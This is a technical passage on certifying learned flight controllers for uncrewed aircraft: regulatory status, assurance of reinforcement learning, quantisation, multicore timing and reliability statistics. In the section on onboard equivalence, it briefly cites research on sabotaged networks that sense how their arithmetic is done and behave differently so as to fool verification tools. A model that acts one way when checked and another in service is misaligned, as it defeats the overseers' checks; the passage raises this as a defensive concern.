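
The bound on generalisation is probably the hardest of these to supply. The applicant must bound, with a stated level of confidence, how far the network's average error over all the inputs it will meet in service can exceed its average error on the training records. Applicants typically combine extensive tests with theory, such as measures of the model's complexity. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to do this.

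Such bounds usually assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. For a camera that reads runway signs, representative images can make this assumption reasonable, because the network's answer doesn't change what the sign looks like. A height controller's errors, however, can take the aircraft into conditions missing from the pilot's records, where the bound no longer applies. A team that trains by imitation can therefore formally meet the data objectives and still have a misleading value of ε, unless it also tests the network in closed loop.

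EASA's wider category of AI assurance also includes data recording and explainability, the ability to give people useful information about how the system reached its result. An aircraft out of contact has no user to inform during the flight, but engineers and accident investigators still need explanations. When they can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

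### Where the rules stand

EASA began publishing guidance on machine learning in 2021. The first paper covered only systems that help people make decisions (Aviation Today, 2021). The current final issue, from March 2024, also covers teamwork between people and AI, but it is not regulation.

The first proposed regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that public comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas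 of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but had not issued it when Ryan wrote.

A learned policy on an aircraft that nobody can reach falls outside that proposal. It fits better under Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. According to EASA (2026), Level 3 makes possible operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still offered only the proposed version for download.

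mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two forms of Level 3. At Level 3A, a person at a distance can step in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, nobody is involved, which matches the pipeline aircraft during a loss of contact. The AI Act requires effective human oversight, and EASA's suggestion for such cases is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the job of a watchful person. This sounds much like an onboard monitor. The post also reports that an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could earn a one-level reduction in its required assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. An applicant can use all this to anticipate what EASA will want, but cannot yet certify an aircraft against it.

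The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and the standard appears to have still been unpublished in early December. Delay was one of EASA's worries about the standard, because the agency wanted to use it in its own rulemaking.

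The first issue will cover both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained offline by supervised learning and only up to DAL C. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue. Before that, it intends to publish a report, which EUROCAE lists for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The first issue could therefore apply if the pipeline team trains its network on a pilot's recorded flights, but not if it trains a network with the same structure by reinforcement learning, even though either network could steer the aircraft into conditions missing from its training.

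The FAA has no general standard for learned models and works case by case. When existing rules don't settle a question, the FAA and the applicant can record an agreed way of showing compliance in an issue paper. The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published its roadmap in 2024. The agency wants to begin with functions of low criticality and regards uncrewed aircraft and cargo operations as good places to gain experience, which should help the pipeline team. EASA also uses project-specific agreements for early applicants, based on its concept papers, which narrows the difference between the two agencies.

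### The FAA's objection to process evidence

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises developing a model over evaluating the deployed one. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The figures in the last column are again hypothetical.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
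|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | 95% of commands within 0.5 metres per second of the pilot's |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD, called intended, and outside it, called unintended | No descent command outside the ODD |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average error of at most 0.2 metres per second |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 95% confidence in that average |
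| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change of 0.1 metres per second in airspeed moves the command by at most 0.2 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | At least 100 records in each of the 600 combinations |

Some of these measures can miss a fault that others expose. The airspeed spike affects just over 1% of an evenly spread test set and adds only about 0.03 metres per second to the average error, so a network with the spike could pass the requirements for precision and expected error. It would badly fail the sensitivity requirement, but only if tested at the affected airspeeds, where its command changes by 5 metres per second as the airspeed changes by 0.1. The FAA's definition of behaviour doesn't help, because the spike lies inside the ODD and the resulting descent therefore counts as "intended".

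The FAA's objection is strong. Training normally starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce two different networks. The records of the data, tools and reviews would be practically identical for both, even if only one network had a dangerous fault. An inspector can't tell from evidence about the process alone which network is on the aircraft.

But the six characteristics can't replace process evidence either, because most of them depend on the data. Precision measures agreement with the expected outputs, so it means little if those outputs are wrong. The Munich group's sign reader scored above 99% on test images that its developers had repeatedly used to improve it. The score doesn't show this reuse, so judging how far to trust the result requires process evidence, in this case a record of how the developers used each dataset.

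Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that separate American and European approvals could make machine learning too expensive for aviation. They want both regulators to accept one text, as happened with DO-178C. Their employers have an interest in a common process because they would have to pay for duplicated work, but preparing two sets of evidence would indeed add cost.

The standards committee answers that the draft already uses performance thresholds. In its presentation, the committee also says that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description fits the inference code better than the network. If a requirement allows 5% of commands to differ noticeably from the pilot's, a network can meet it and still give a dangerous command. The safety case then depends on which commands fall in that 5%, so the FAA is right to want evidence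 about them from the deployed model.

### Two early applications

Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, the DAL D network from the previous section, is the clearest example of the FAA's method. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a function with little effect on safety so that it and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a network requires. Collins first submitted a paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper covering several of its technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment). The FAA gave the network no leniency for being only one part of a larger program.

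The older algorithm probably supplied the training answers. If so, Collins had an important advantage because its engineers could calculate the right answer for any new test input. The pipeline team has only the pilot's recorded commands, and no pilot has flown every situation the aircraft might meet.

The issue paper settles how Collins may show compliance, but it is not an approval of the equipment. There appears to be no public report of such an approval as of December 2026.

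Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a visual traffic detector with the American avionics maker Avidyne and sought certification at DAL C. Aviation Today (2021) describes a system of aviation-grade cameras and a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, with conventional processing before and after the network. A tracking filter combines detections to establish whether an object is an aircraft. Daedalean also worked with EASA on a report about learning assurance for this kind of system. The detector would be a more demanding precedent than the cruise-level adviser because its DAL is higher and because nobody can list every possible image of an approaching aircraft. It seems not to have been approved by December 2026.

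Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning applications by the end of 2025. In a September overview for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no approved product. EASA may still have approved one by then, although it would probably have mentioned a first approval.

Both applications inform a pilot rather than control the aircraft. The pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion or look outside for other aircraft, so success with either application would provide little evidence about a network that issues descent commands twenty times a second without human supervision.

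### When the policy learns by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning removes much of what the W-shaped process examines, because the policy learns from its own attempts rather than from a set of inputs with correct answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute called AMLAS-RL, adapted from AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument, and after a failure, the team returns to an earlier stage.

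A reviewer can mark a single output right or wrong in supervised learning, but often can't in reinforcement learning, because people often don't know the best command in each state. That is one reason for using reinforcement learning. A climb command at 80 metres may be sensible or wasteful, depending on what the aircraft does over the next ten seconds. Imrie and colleagues therefore write requirements for whole sequences of actions. When the policy fully controls the machine, these requirements are nearly the same as those for the machine.

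The data stage produces three plans instead of three datasets. The training plan covers matters such as the simulator and how each practice run begins and ends. The developers use an internal test plan to choose among their models. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work. This separation would have prevented the problem with the Munich test images.

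AMLAS assesses data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS-RL turns these criteria into requirements for the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real machine's dynamics, generate realistic sensor readings and cover the operating environment. During training, the policy must also visit important states often enough, which is difficult to ensure because its choices affect which states it reaches. Those choices depend on the reward, so changing the reward also changes the data. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between their data and learning stages to future work.

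They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. Its network receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and outputs a speed for each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. In at least 60% of missions, it must reach the goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide in no more than 10% of missions.

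The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal, multiplied by a constant, minus a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for hitting the obstacle. It does not directly include any of the three requirements. The total penalty is 2 for twenty steps in unsafe zones and 2.1 for twenty-one, so exceeding the limit of 20 adds only the usual 0.1. The team must therefore check after training whether the vehicle meets the requirements.

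A reward also needs careful review. The printed formula in Imrie and colleagues' paper subtracts a cost, but gives the cost as −0.1 or −10. Taken literally, this awards the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle, so the actual program presumably has the right sign. The properties for the formal analysis contain a similar error. The text assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the goal, then requires code 2 in at least 60% of missions. The published results suggest that the analysis used the right codes. On a real project, either mistake could get into the program, and the inference code would still run without error.

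The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 missions. The verification team then ran 500 random missions and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used data from 5,000 more runs to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's journey and used model-checking software to calculate the chance of each outcome.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
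|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' test, the random verification and the model checking, but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the data stage to reconsider all three plans, and the vehicle never reached deployment. This failure is the study's most useful result because the developers' random missions did not reveal it. Collisions stayed below 10% even from the difficult starting positions, but time in unsafe zones rose sharply. One possible reason is that the reward penalizes a collision a hundred times as heavily as a step in an unsafe zone, although the study didn't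 test this.

The passing results are less convincing. In the developers' test, the vehicle succeeded in 602 missions, only two more than the minimum, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. The safety requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps per mission, but the tests report an average. If the vehicle spent no time in the zones in half the missions and 32 steps there in the other half, the average would be 16, yet half the missions would break the limit. The model checking adds little independent support because its probabilities came from runs of the same policy in the same simulator.

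For the pipeline aircraft, the equivalent of starting beside the obstacle would be starting a run at 60 metres in a fast descent, or just after a gust has pushed the aircraft towards a ridge. An independent team should choose these cases before seeing how the policy behaves. It should also report the lowest height in every run, because the average height could be 100 metres even if several runs ended in crashes.

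The delivery vehicle existed only in simulation, so Imrie and colleagues could assume that their simulator represented its world perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. The pipeline team can't make that assumption. Air often sinks on the downwind side of a ridge, and if the simulator leaves this out, training may favour crossing ridges with very little height to spare. The resulting policy would pass both the developers' tests and the independent verification if they used the same simulator.

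## Evidence from the onboard computer and from service without a live link

Most training evidence is about the network running on a ground computer. The aircraft carries a converted copy, which can give slightly different commands and has to produce each one on time while sharing the processor with other programs. Once the aircraft flies out of contact, engineers can't find out how the copy behaved until the aircraft lands.

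### How the flying network differs from the trained one

Developers usually train a network with software such as PyTorch, export it to a neutral file format, and use another program to turn that file into instructions for the onboard computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describes how the converted network can differ from the original. The two computers may handle edge cases differently or use different default settings. Software libraries also contain several versions of the same operation, and developers choose whichever runs fastest on the hardware.

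The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the answer, because computers round most results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In a common 64-bit format, a computer working from left to right can round 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and get 0, but it gets 1 if it first subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³. The numbers inside a controller are much smaller, and the differences are usually tiny. But a processor that adds in parallel may use a different order each time, so the same input may not give exactly the same command twice.

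Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, makes a larger difference. For n bits and weights between α and β, the step size is s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1). If the range is centred on zero, the computer stores each weight w as the whole number nearest to w/s; for other ranges, the formula also subtracts an offset. With eight bits and a range from −2 to 2, s is 4/255, or about 0.0157.

Suppose a version of the pipeline network scores two commands, "climb" and "descend", and the aircraft follows the command with the higher score. Each score is a weighted sum of two neurons' outputs, which are currently 3 and 2.

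| Command | Trained weights | Trained score | Stored weights | Onboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.65, 0.43 | 2.81 | 41, 27 | 177 |
| Descend | 0.51, 0.62 | 2.77 | 33, 40 | 179 |

The trained network climbs and the onboard copy descends, although rounding changed no weight by more than 0.008. For these neuron outputs, rounding can change the gap between the scores by at most 0.08, so testers should look for states where the gap is smaller than that. The original pipeline network outputs a vertical speed instead of scores, so a small rounding error changes its command only slightly.

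Neuron outputs need a range too. In static quantisation, developers run sample data through the network and fix the ranges from the outputs they observe. If no sample pushed a neuron above 6, the onboard copy may cap it at 6 even when a fast descent towards a ridge would have produced 9. The copy could therefore differ most from the original network in an emergency. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the ranges for every input, which takes time. A third method simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it before testing.

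Quantisation helps certification in one way, because sums of whole numbers are exact as long as the totals fit in memory. The climb score is therefore 177 whatever order the processor adds the numbers in. A team can avoid much of the trouble with rounding by quantising early and then assuring the whole-number version of the network.

### Testing that the two versions match

The strictest test of equivalence requires the same output from both versions for every input, which Cima and colleagues consider probably unreachable. A weaker condition is

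|f_onboard(x) − f_trained(x)| < ε for every input x,

where ε might be 0.05 metres per second for the pipeline aircraft. Weaker still is agreement on average, or with high probability. For a controller, this last version gives little protection. If 99.9% of commands agree, an aircraft issuing twenty a second still receives a different one every 50 seconds on average, and the disagreements might all occur close to the ground.

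Running the test set on both computers can reveal a violation of the ε condition but cannot rule one out. EASA therefore expects applicants to need specific verification methods, such as mathematical proof, to show that conversion has preserved the network's properties. It also asks for tests on the target computer, first with the machine-learning constituent alone and then with its sensors and neighbouring systems. These tests must cover every pair of ODD parameters. The pipeline aircraft has ten bands of height, ten of vertical speed and six of airspeed, so a hundred well-chosen tests could cover every pair and leave 500 of the 600 combinations untried.

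A team can also avoid much of the comparison by measuring the onboard network directly. As Cima and colleagues point out, bounds on generalisation usually depend on the data, the type of network and the errors observed, not on how the weights were trained. The team can therefore calculate them from the onboard computer's own results, although the theory must then cover quantised networks. EASA does not require an analysis of the differences between platforms if all the verification is done on the onboard computer. This seems better, since it also supplies the evidence about the deployed model that the FAA wants, but it can be slow. A camera network that handles six images a second would need 46 hours to process a million test images, while the 353-weight network could process a million inputs quickly.

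Direct testing also helps against sabotage. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verification program they tried gave wrong results on these networks. Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to produce this behaviour, but a team that starts from someone else's trained model can't rule out sabotage by examining the model on a ground computer.

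### Delivering the command on time

At twenty commands a second, the computer has 50 milliseconds to read the sensors, run the network and send the result. Certification depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can ever take on that computer. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that modern processors have features that make an instruction's duration depend on what ran before it. A thousand timed runs therefore don't establish the worst case, because the slowest sequence may never come up in testing.

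Processors with several cores add another difficulty, because the cores run separate programs but share memory and the connections to it. Suppose the network takes 20 milliseconds when it runs alone. If a mapping program on another core starts reading large terrain files, the two programs compete for access to memory, and the network might take 60 milliseconds even though its code hasn't changed.

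The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) uses the term "interference channel" for a route by which one program can disturb another. At DAL A and B, the applicant must find these channels, verify the protection against them, and show that the programs together never demand more than the processor can supply. At DAL C, an applicant can often skip the interference analysis, but must then test with all the programs running at once. The guidance doesn't apply at DAL D, although programs at that level can miss deadlines for the same reasons. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes the hazard in almost the same words.

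Deciding in advance how tasks share the processor's cores removes some of the uncertainty. In *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, Ruiz assigns every task permanently to one core and makes cores queue for shared data. If each of n cores holds the data for at most C at a time, no core waits more than (n − 1)C, which is 60 microseconds for four cores and a C of 20 microseconds. This bound covers only time spent in the queue. Ruiz, whose company AdaCore makes the software described, acknowledges that many interference channels lie deep in the hardware, where programs can't manage them directly.

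A single late command would hardly matter to the pipeline aircraft, which descends only 25 centimetres in 50 milliseconds at 5 metres per second. But a four-second delay would take it from 70 metres to the 50-metre floor. The delay could also affect a monitor running on another core of the same processor, which is a good reason to follow the FAA's suggestion of a "safety net" independent of the processor.

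### Why graphics processors are hard to approve

The pipeline network needs 6,400 multiplications a second, which almost any processor can manage. Daedalean's camera systems need between two and five trillion operations a second for each camera. According to Cima and colleagues, the ordinary processors that come with certification evidence are too slow for this work. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast enough, but Daedalean prefers chips whose circuits it can configure itself, for reasons it gives in an appendix to the report.

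Many of its reasons concern AMC 20-152A, EASA's guidance on airborne electronic hardware. Under this guidance, an applicant who buys a complex chip should have its manual, follow its list of known faults and show that the chip suits its intended use. GPU makers treat much of this information as trade secrets. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements and still didn't get enough information to complete its analysis. One AMD chip carries about 650 kilobytes of built-in code that controls power and scheduling, which an outsider can't assess without the maker's full cooperation. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can route data differently and take different amounts of time to do the same calculation.

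The appendix also assesses GPUs against a draft of AMC 20-193, which assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. A GPU continually distributes small pieces of work among thousands of cores, using methods that its maker keeps secret. Daedalean suggests that an applicant might still be able to model the timing by measuring the few sets of instructions that all the pieces of work follow. Daedalean concludes that compliance is "not infeasible" but hard.

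The FAA's version exempts some graphics processors that work only under another core's control, but only if the two don't share memory or certain other connections. The exemption may not help much. Daedalean warns that a graphics processor can take over the connection to main memory and slow the central processor, and that the information needed to prevent this is unlikely to be available.

Daedalean had already chosen the competing type of chip when it wrote the appendix in 2021. EASA says the public report omitted the appendix until January 2024 for confidentiality. Some details may be out of date, but EASA agrees with the main point in its own guidance of March 2024. It considers configurable and custom chips covered by existing rules and says that GPUs will need new rules.

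Multicore processors have made more progress. AviTrader's *Collins Aerospace secures first FAA approval for multi-core processor* reports that in 2024 Collins obtained the FAA's first equipment approval for a processor with all its cores in use. The processor drives a cockpit display rather than the flight controls, but it can host software at every DAL and had completed more than 6,000 hours of flight tests. The approval shows that an applicant can control interference between cores well enough for the most critical software, though it provides little evidence about GPUs.

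### What the aircraft records

EASA distinguishes three uses for recordings from an AI system: operators check that their flights are safe, manufacturers look for departures from expected behaviour, and investigators reconstruct accidents. Recording must start no later than the AI system does and continue for as long as it runs. The data must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA also wants the aircraft to check whether the AI system's inputs are still within the ODD and its outputs within their expected limits, and to record the results.

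This is easy for the pipeline aircraft, because three inputs and one command, at four bytes each and twenty times a second, fill a little over a megabyte an hour. A 12-megapixel colour camera taking six pictures a second would produce nearly 800 gigabytes an hour without compression, so designers would have to compress or discard images and might lose the detail that caused the network's error.

Because the weights are fixed, engineers can feed the recorded inputs to a copy of the network on the ground and inspect every neuron. This works only if the copy reproduces the onboard arithmetic. In the "climb" and "descend" example, replaying the flight on the original network would output "climb" even though the aircraft did not climb.

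### Finding problems after landing

After each flight, the operator can upload the recording, or only the alerts and a summary if the files are too large. Software then compares many flights with the training data and can detect drift even when no single flight looks unusual. If the aircraft spent 2% of its time below 60 metres in the training records and spends 6% there in service, the inputs have drifted, and the evidence based on those records is weaker.

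Near misses can be harder to find than drift because the recording contains the sensors' errors. If wet vegetation makes the altimeter read 5 metres too high, an aircraft that sinks to 47 metres records a height of 52, so every height in the file is above the floor. Engineers would need a separate reference, such as satellite positions combined with an accurate terrain map, to notice the violation.

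Rare faults also take time to appear. If twenty pipeline aircraft each fly four hours a day, and a fault causes a dangerous descent once in 1,000 flight hours, the first descent would come after about twelve days on average. If correcting the fault then took sixty days, the fleet would average about five more descents before the fix. The operator can shorten this period by grounding the aircraft or excluding the affected conditions from the ODD, which is much quicker than retraining.

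### Approving an update

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed framework rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems for now, so any correction requires retraining the policy on the ground and giving the regulator new evidence.

A correction to ordinary code may affect only a few lines, and reviewers can trace what depends on them, whereas retraining can change all 353 weights and alter commands in situations unrelated to the fault. The team could freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the 17 numbers in the output layer, but each of those still affects commands throughout the ODD. EASA applies nearly all of its learning-assurance objectives to a model adapted in this way. As with a new onboard computer, it also wants the evidence reviewed again when an approved model moves to another place, function or training tool, even if the weights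 stay the same.

Engineers can run old flight recordings through the new network to see where its commands differ from the recorded ones. But after the first different command, the aircraft would have followed a different path, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new network would have encountered. Engineers therefore need simulation or new test flights to learn where the updated policy would take the aircraft.

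### When the link drops

Drones that normally have a link usually have a preset response to losing it, such as continuing, circling until the signal returns, flying home or landing. Each response has hazards. A straight line home may cross a ridge that the outbound route avoided. Circling drains the battery, and landing at once may put the aircraft on a road. For the pipeline aircraft, a sensible plan might be to continue for two minutes, since hills often block the signal briefly, and then return along the route it has already flown.

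The designer must also check that the learned policy suits this plan. If the return leg climbs to 350 metres, above the ODD's 300-metre limit, the policy has no assurance there and another controller should fly that leg. An aircraft designed to fly out of contact needs a different trigger, because having no link is normal for it. It could turn back when a sensor degrades or the battery falls below a set level. Cima and colleagues expect a similar response with the fully autonomous version of Daedalean's traffic detector. When the detector reports that poor light or a malfunction has reduced its performance, the aircraft's higher-level system must act to restore the safety margin.

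### What delayed oversight can correct

A live supervisor and an engineer with last month's recordings are good at different things.

| Problem | Live supervisor | Review after landing |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous descent lasting ten seconds | Can stop it, if the supervisor reacts in time | Can explain it and help prevent a repeat |
| A descent from 70 to 50 metres in four seconds | May react too late | Can explain it |
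| An altimeter error that grows slowly over months | Will probably miss it | Can find it with an independent height reference |
| A rare fault shared by the whole fleet | Sees one event at a time | Can connect events from different aircraft |

Live monitoring therefore provides less protection than one might expect for a controller that operates this close to the ground. Review after landing can find patterns that a live supervisor would miss, but it can't help the first aircraft that encounters a fault.

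The recordings also come mainly from aircraft that returned. EASA asks for crash-resistant memory that keeps its data without power, along with a means of finding it. If the pipeline aircraft hits a remote hillside and nobody recovers the memory, engineers lose the data from the flight they most need to study. A live link would have sent them all but the last few seconds of it.

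## Statistical evidence: how much testing supports a failure rate

Test flights and service recordings both give the number of hours flown without a dangerous failure. An applicant wants to use that number to support a claim about the failure rate.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn), which falls as λ rises. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is the λ at which this probability is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so after n failure-free hours the applicant can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

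Rearranged, the rule gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support a target failure rate. The last column assumes twenty pipeline aircraft, each flying four hours a day.

| DAL | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for twenty aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 38 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

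A single aircraft flying without a break would need about 342,000 years to reach 3 billion hours.

These figures assume no failures during testing. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 10⁻⁵ target would take 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. A policy that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. Even a policy ten times better than the target has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the test. If the team then retrains the network, the hour count restarts at zero because the earlier hours tested different weights.

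### The case against testing for very low rates

In 1993, two papers examined whether engineers could avoid the long-known amount of testing needed to support a very low failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy of the software until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

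Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to shorten testing. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the improvement and extrapolate it. Using published data on six programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug before a program reached the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The second is to run tests faster than real time. This helps with a program that receives one input a month, but much less with a flight controller, which receives ten or more a second.

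Redundancy can make system failures much rarer, but only if the redundant programs fail independently, which is hard to confirm by testing. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. An applicant can confirm that independence only by observing joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures in question. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Independence is equally hard to confirm for the Munich group's pair of sign-reading networks.

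Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

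A policy that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. For the same chance of running another billion hours without failure, it would first need a billion failure-free hours.

An observer with prior knowledge can claim more, but most of the claim comes from that knowledge. Under one simple choice of prior, someone who already gives the program an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours will raise that figure only to a million after a 1,000-hour test without failures.

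Littlewood and Strigini also considered the track record of the development method. If a method has met its reliability target on all ten previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at 11 in 12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, which is far too high for an airliner. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

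### What prior evidence can add

To use prior evidence, Bayesian methods normally require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, to autonomous vehicles. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

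Suppose the pipeline team is 90% confident, from other evidence, that its policy fails no more than once in a billion hours, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10% is that the true rate is just above 10⁻⁵, where it is hardest to detect. Running n hours without a failure multiplies the odds of that case by about e^(−n/100,000), so the team needs about 75,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000. If it starts with only 50% confidence, it needs 294,000 hours, almost as many as without the other evidence.

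*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that relatively high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. This is a fair reply to the 1993 papers for moderate targets, but not for the lowest ones. For 10⁻⁹, an equally strong prior would still leave about 750 million hours of testing. The prior also needs supporting evidence, which for hand-written code might come from reviews and requirements tracing. Those are the parts of DO-178C that work least well for a network's weights.

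### Error rates per command

A team could count commands instead of hours. Suppose it tests the network on n independent cases and finds that a fraction ê of the commands are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far ê is likely to be from the true error rate e:

P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). To estimate the error rate to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, the team needs about 1.8 million independent cases.

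The inequality applies only if the team fixed the network before looking at the test cases, so it doesn't apply to the training records, which were used to choose the weights. The simplest bound for training records has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If each of the 353 weights occupies one byte, there are 2²⁸²⁴ possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once replaces ln(40) with ln(40 × 2²⁸²⁴), which raises the number of records needed to about 980 million. More refined bounds need fewer records, but the comparison shows the value of keeping test cases unseen until the network is fixed.

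An accuracy of 0.001 is also of little use for a height controller. The pipeline aircraft issues 72,000 commands an hour, so an error rate of 0.001 means 72 wrong commands an hour. A limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous commands per hour is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per command. Measuring the rate that finely using Hoeffding's inequality would take about 10²⁰ cases. The 3/n rule needs fewer cases when events are rare, but it still requires about 22 billion commands with no dangerous ones among them, which takes the same 300,000 hours as before.

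### Why one flight is not thousands of samples

At twenty observations a second, one aircraft records 1.8 million observations in about 26 hours. These are far from independent, because the height changes by only 25 centimetres between observations even in a fast descent, and the same wind or altimeter error may last for the whole flight. If each flight counts as a single sample, and each of the twenty aircraft flies once a day, collecting 1.8 million samples takes about 250 years.

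The right count lies between these extremes and depends on the fault. One that appears at a particular airspeed may have hundreds of chances to occur in a flight, while one caused by a badly calibrated altimeter has only one. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, who worked on cameras that detect other aircraft, therefore recommend in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that the final test data come at least from separate flights, and preferably from an independent party.

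Ignoring dependence between tests can make the results badly misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe independence between a classifier's successive decisions as "only approximate, at best". *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with one who allows for some doubt about it. As clean tests accumulate, the first assessor's confidence rises towards certainty, while the second assessor's most cautious estimate rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run of successes could mean either that the system is very reliable or that each test largely repeats the one before it.

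Salako and Muhammad show that if logs record failures without their type, an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the logs cautiously. The pipeline aircraft's log should therefore distinguish an unnecessary climb from a descent towards the ground.

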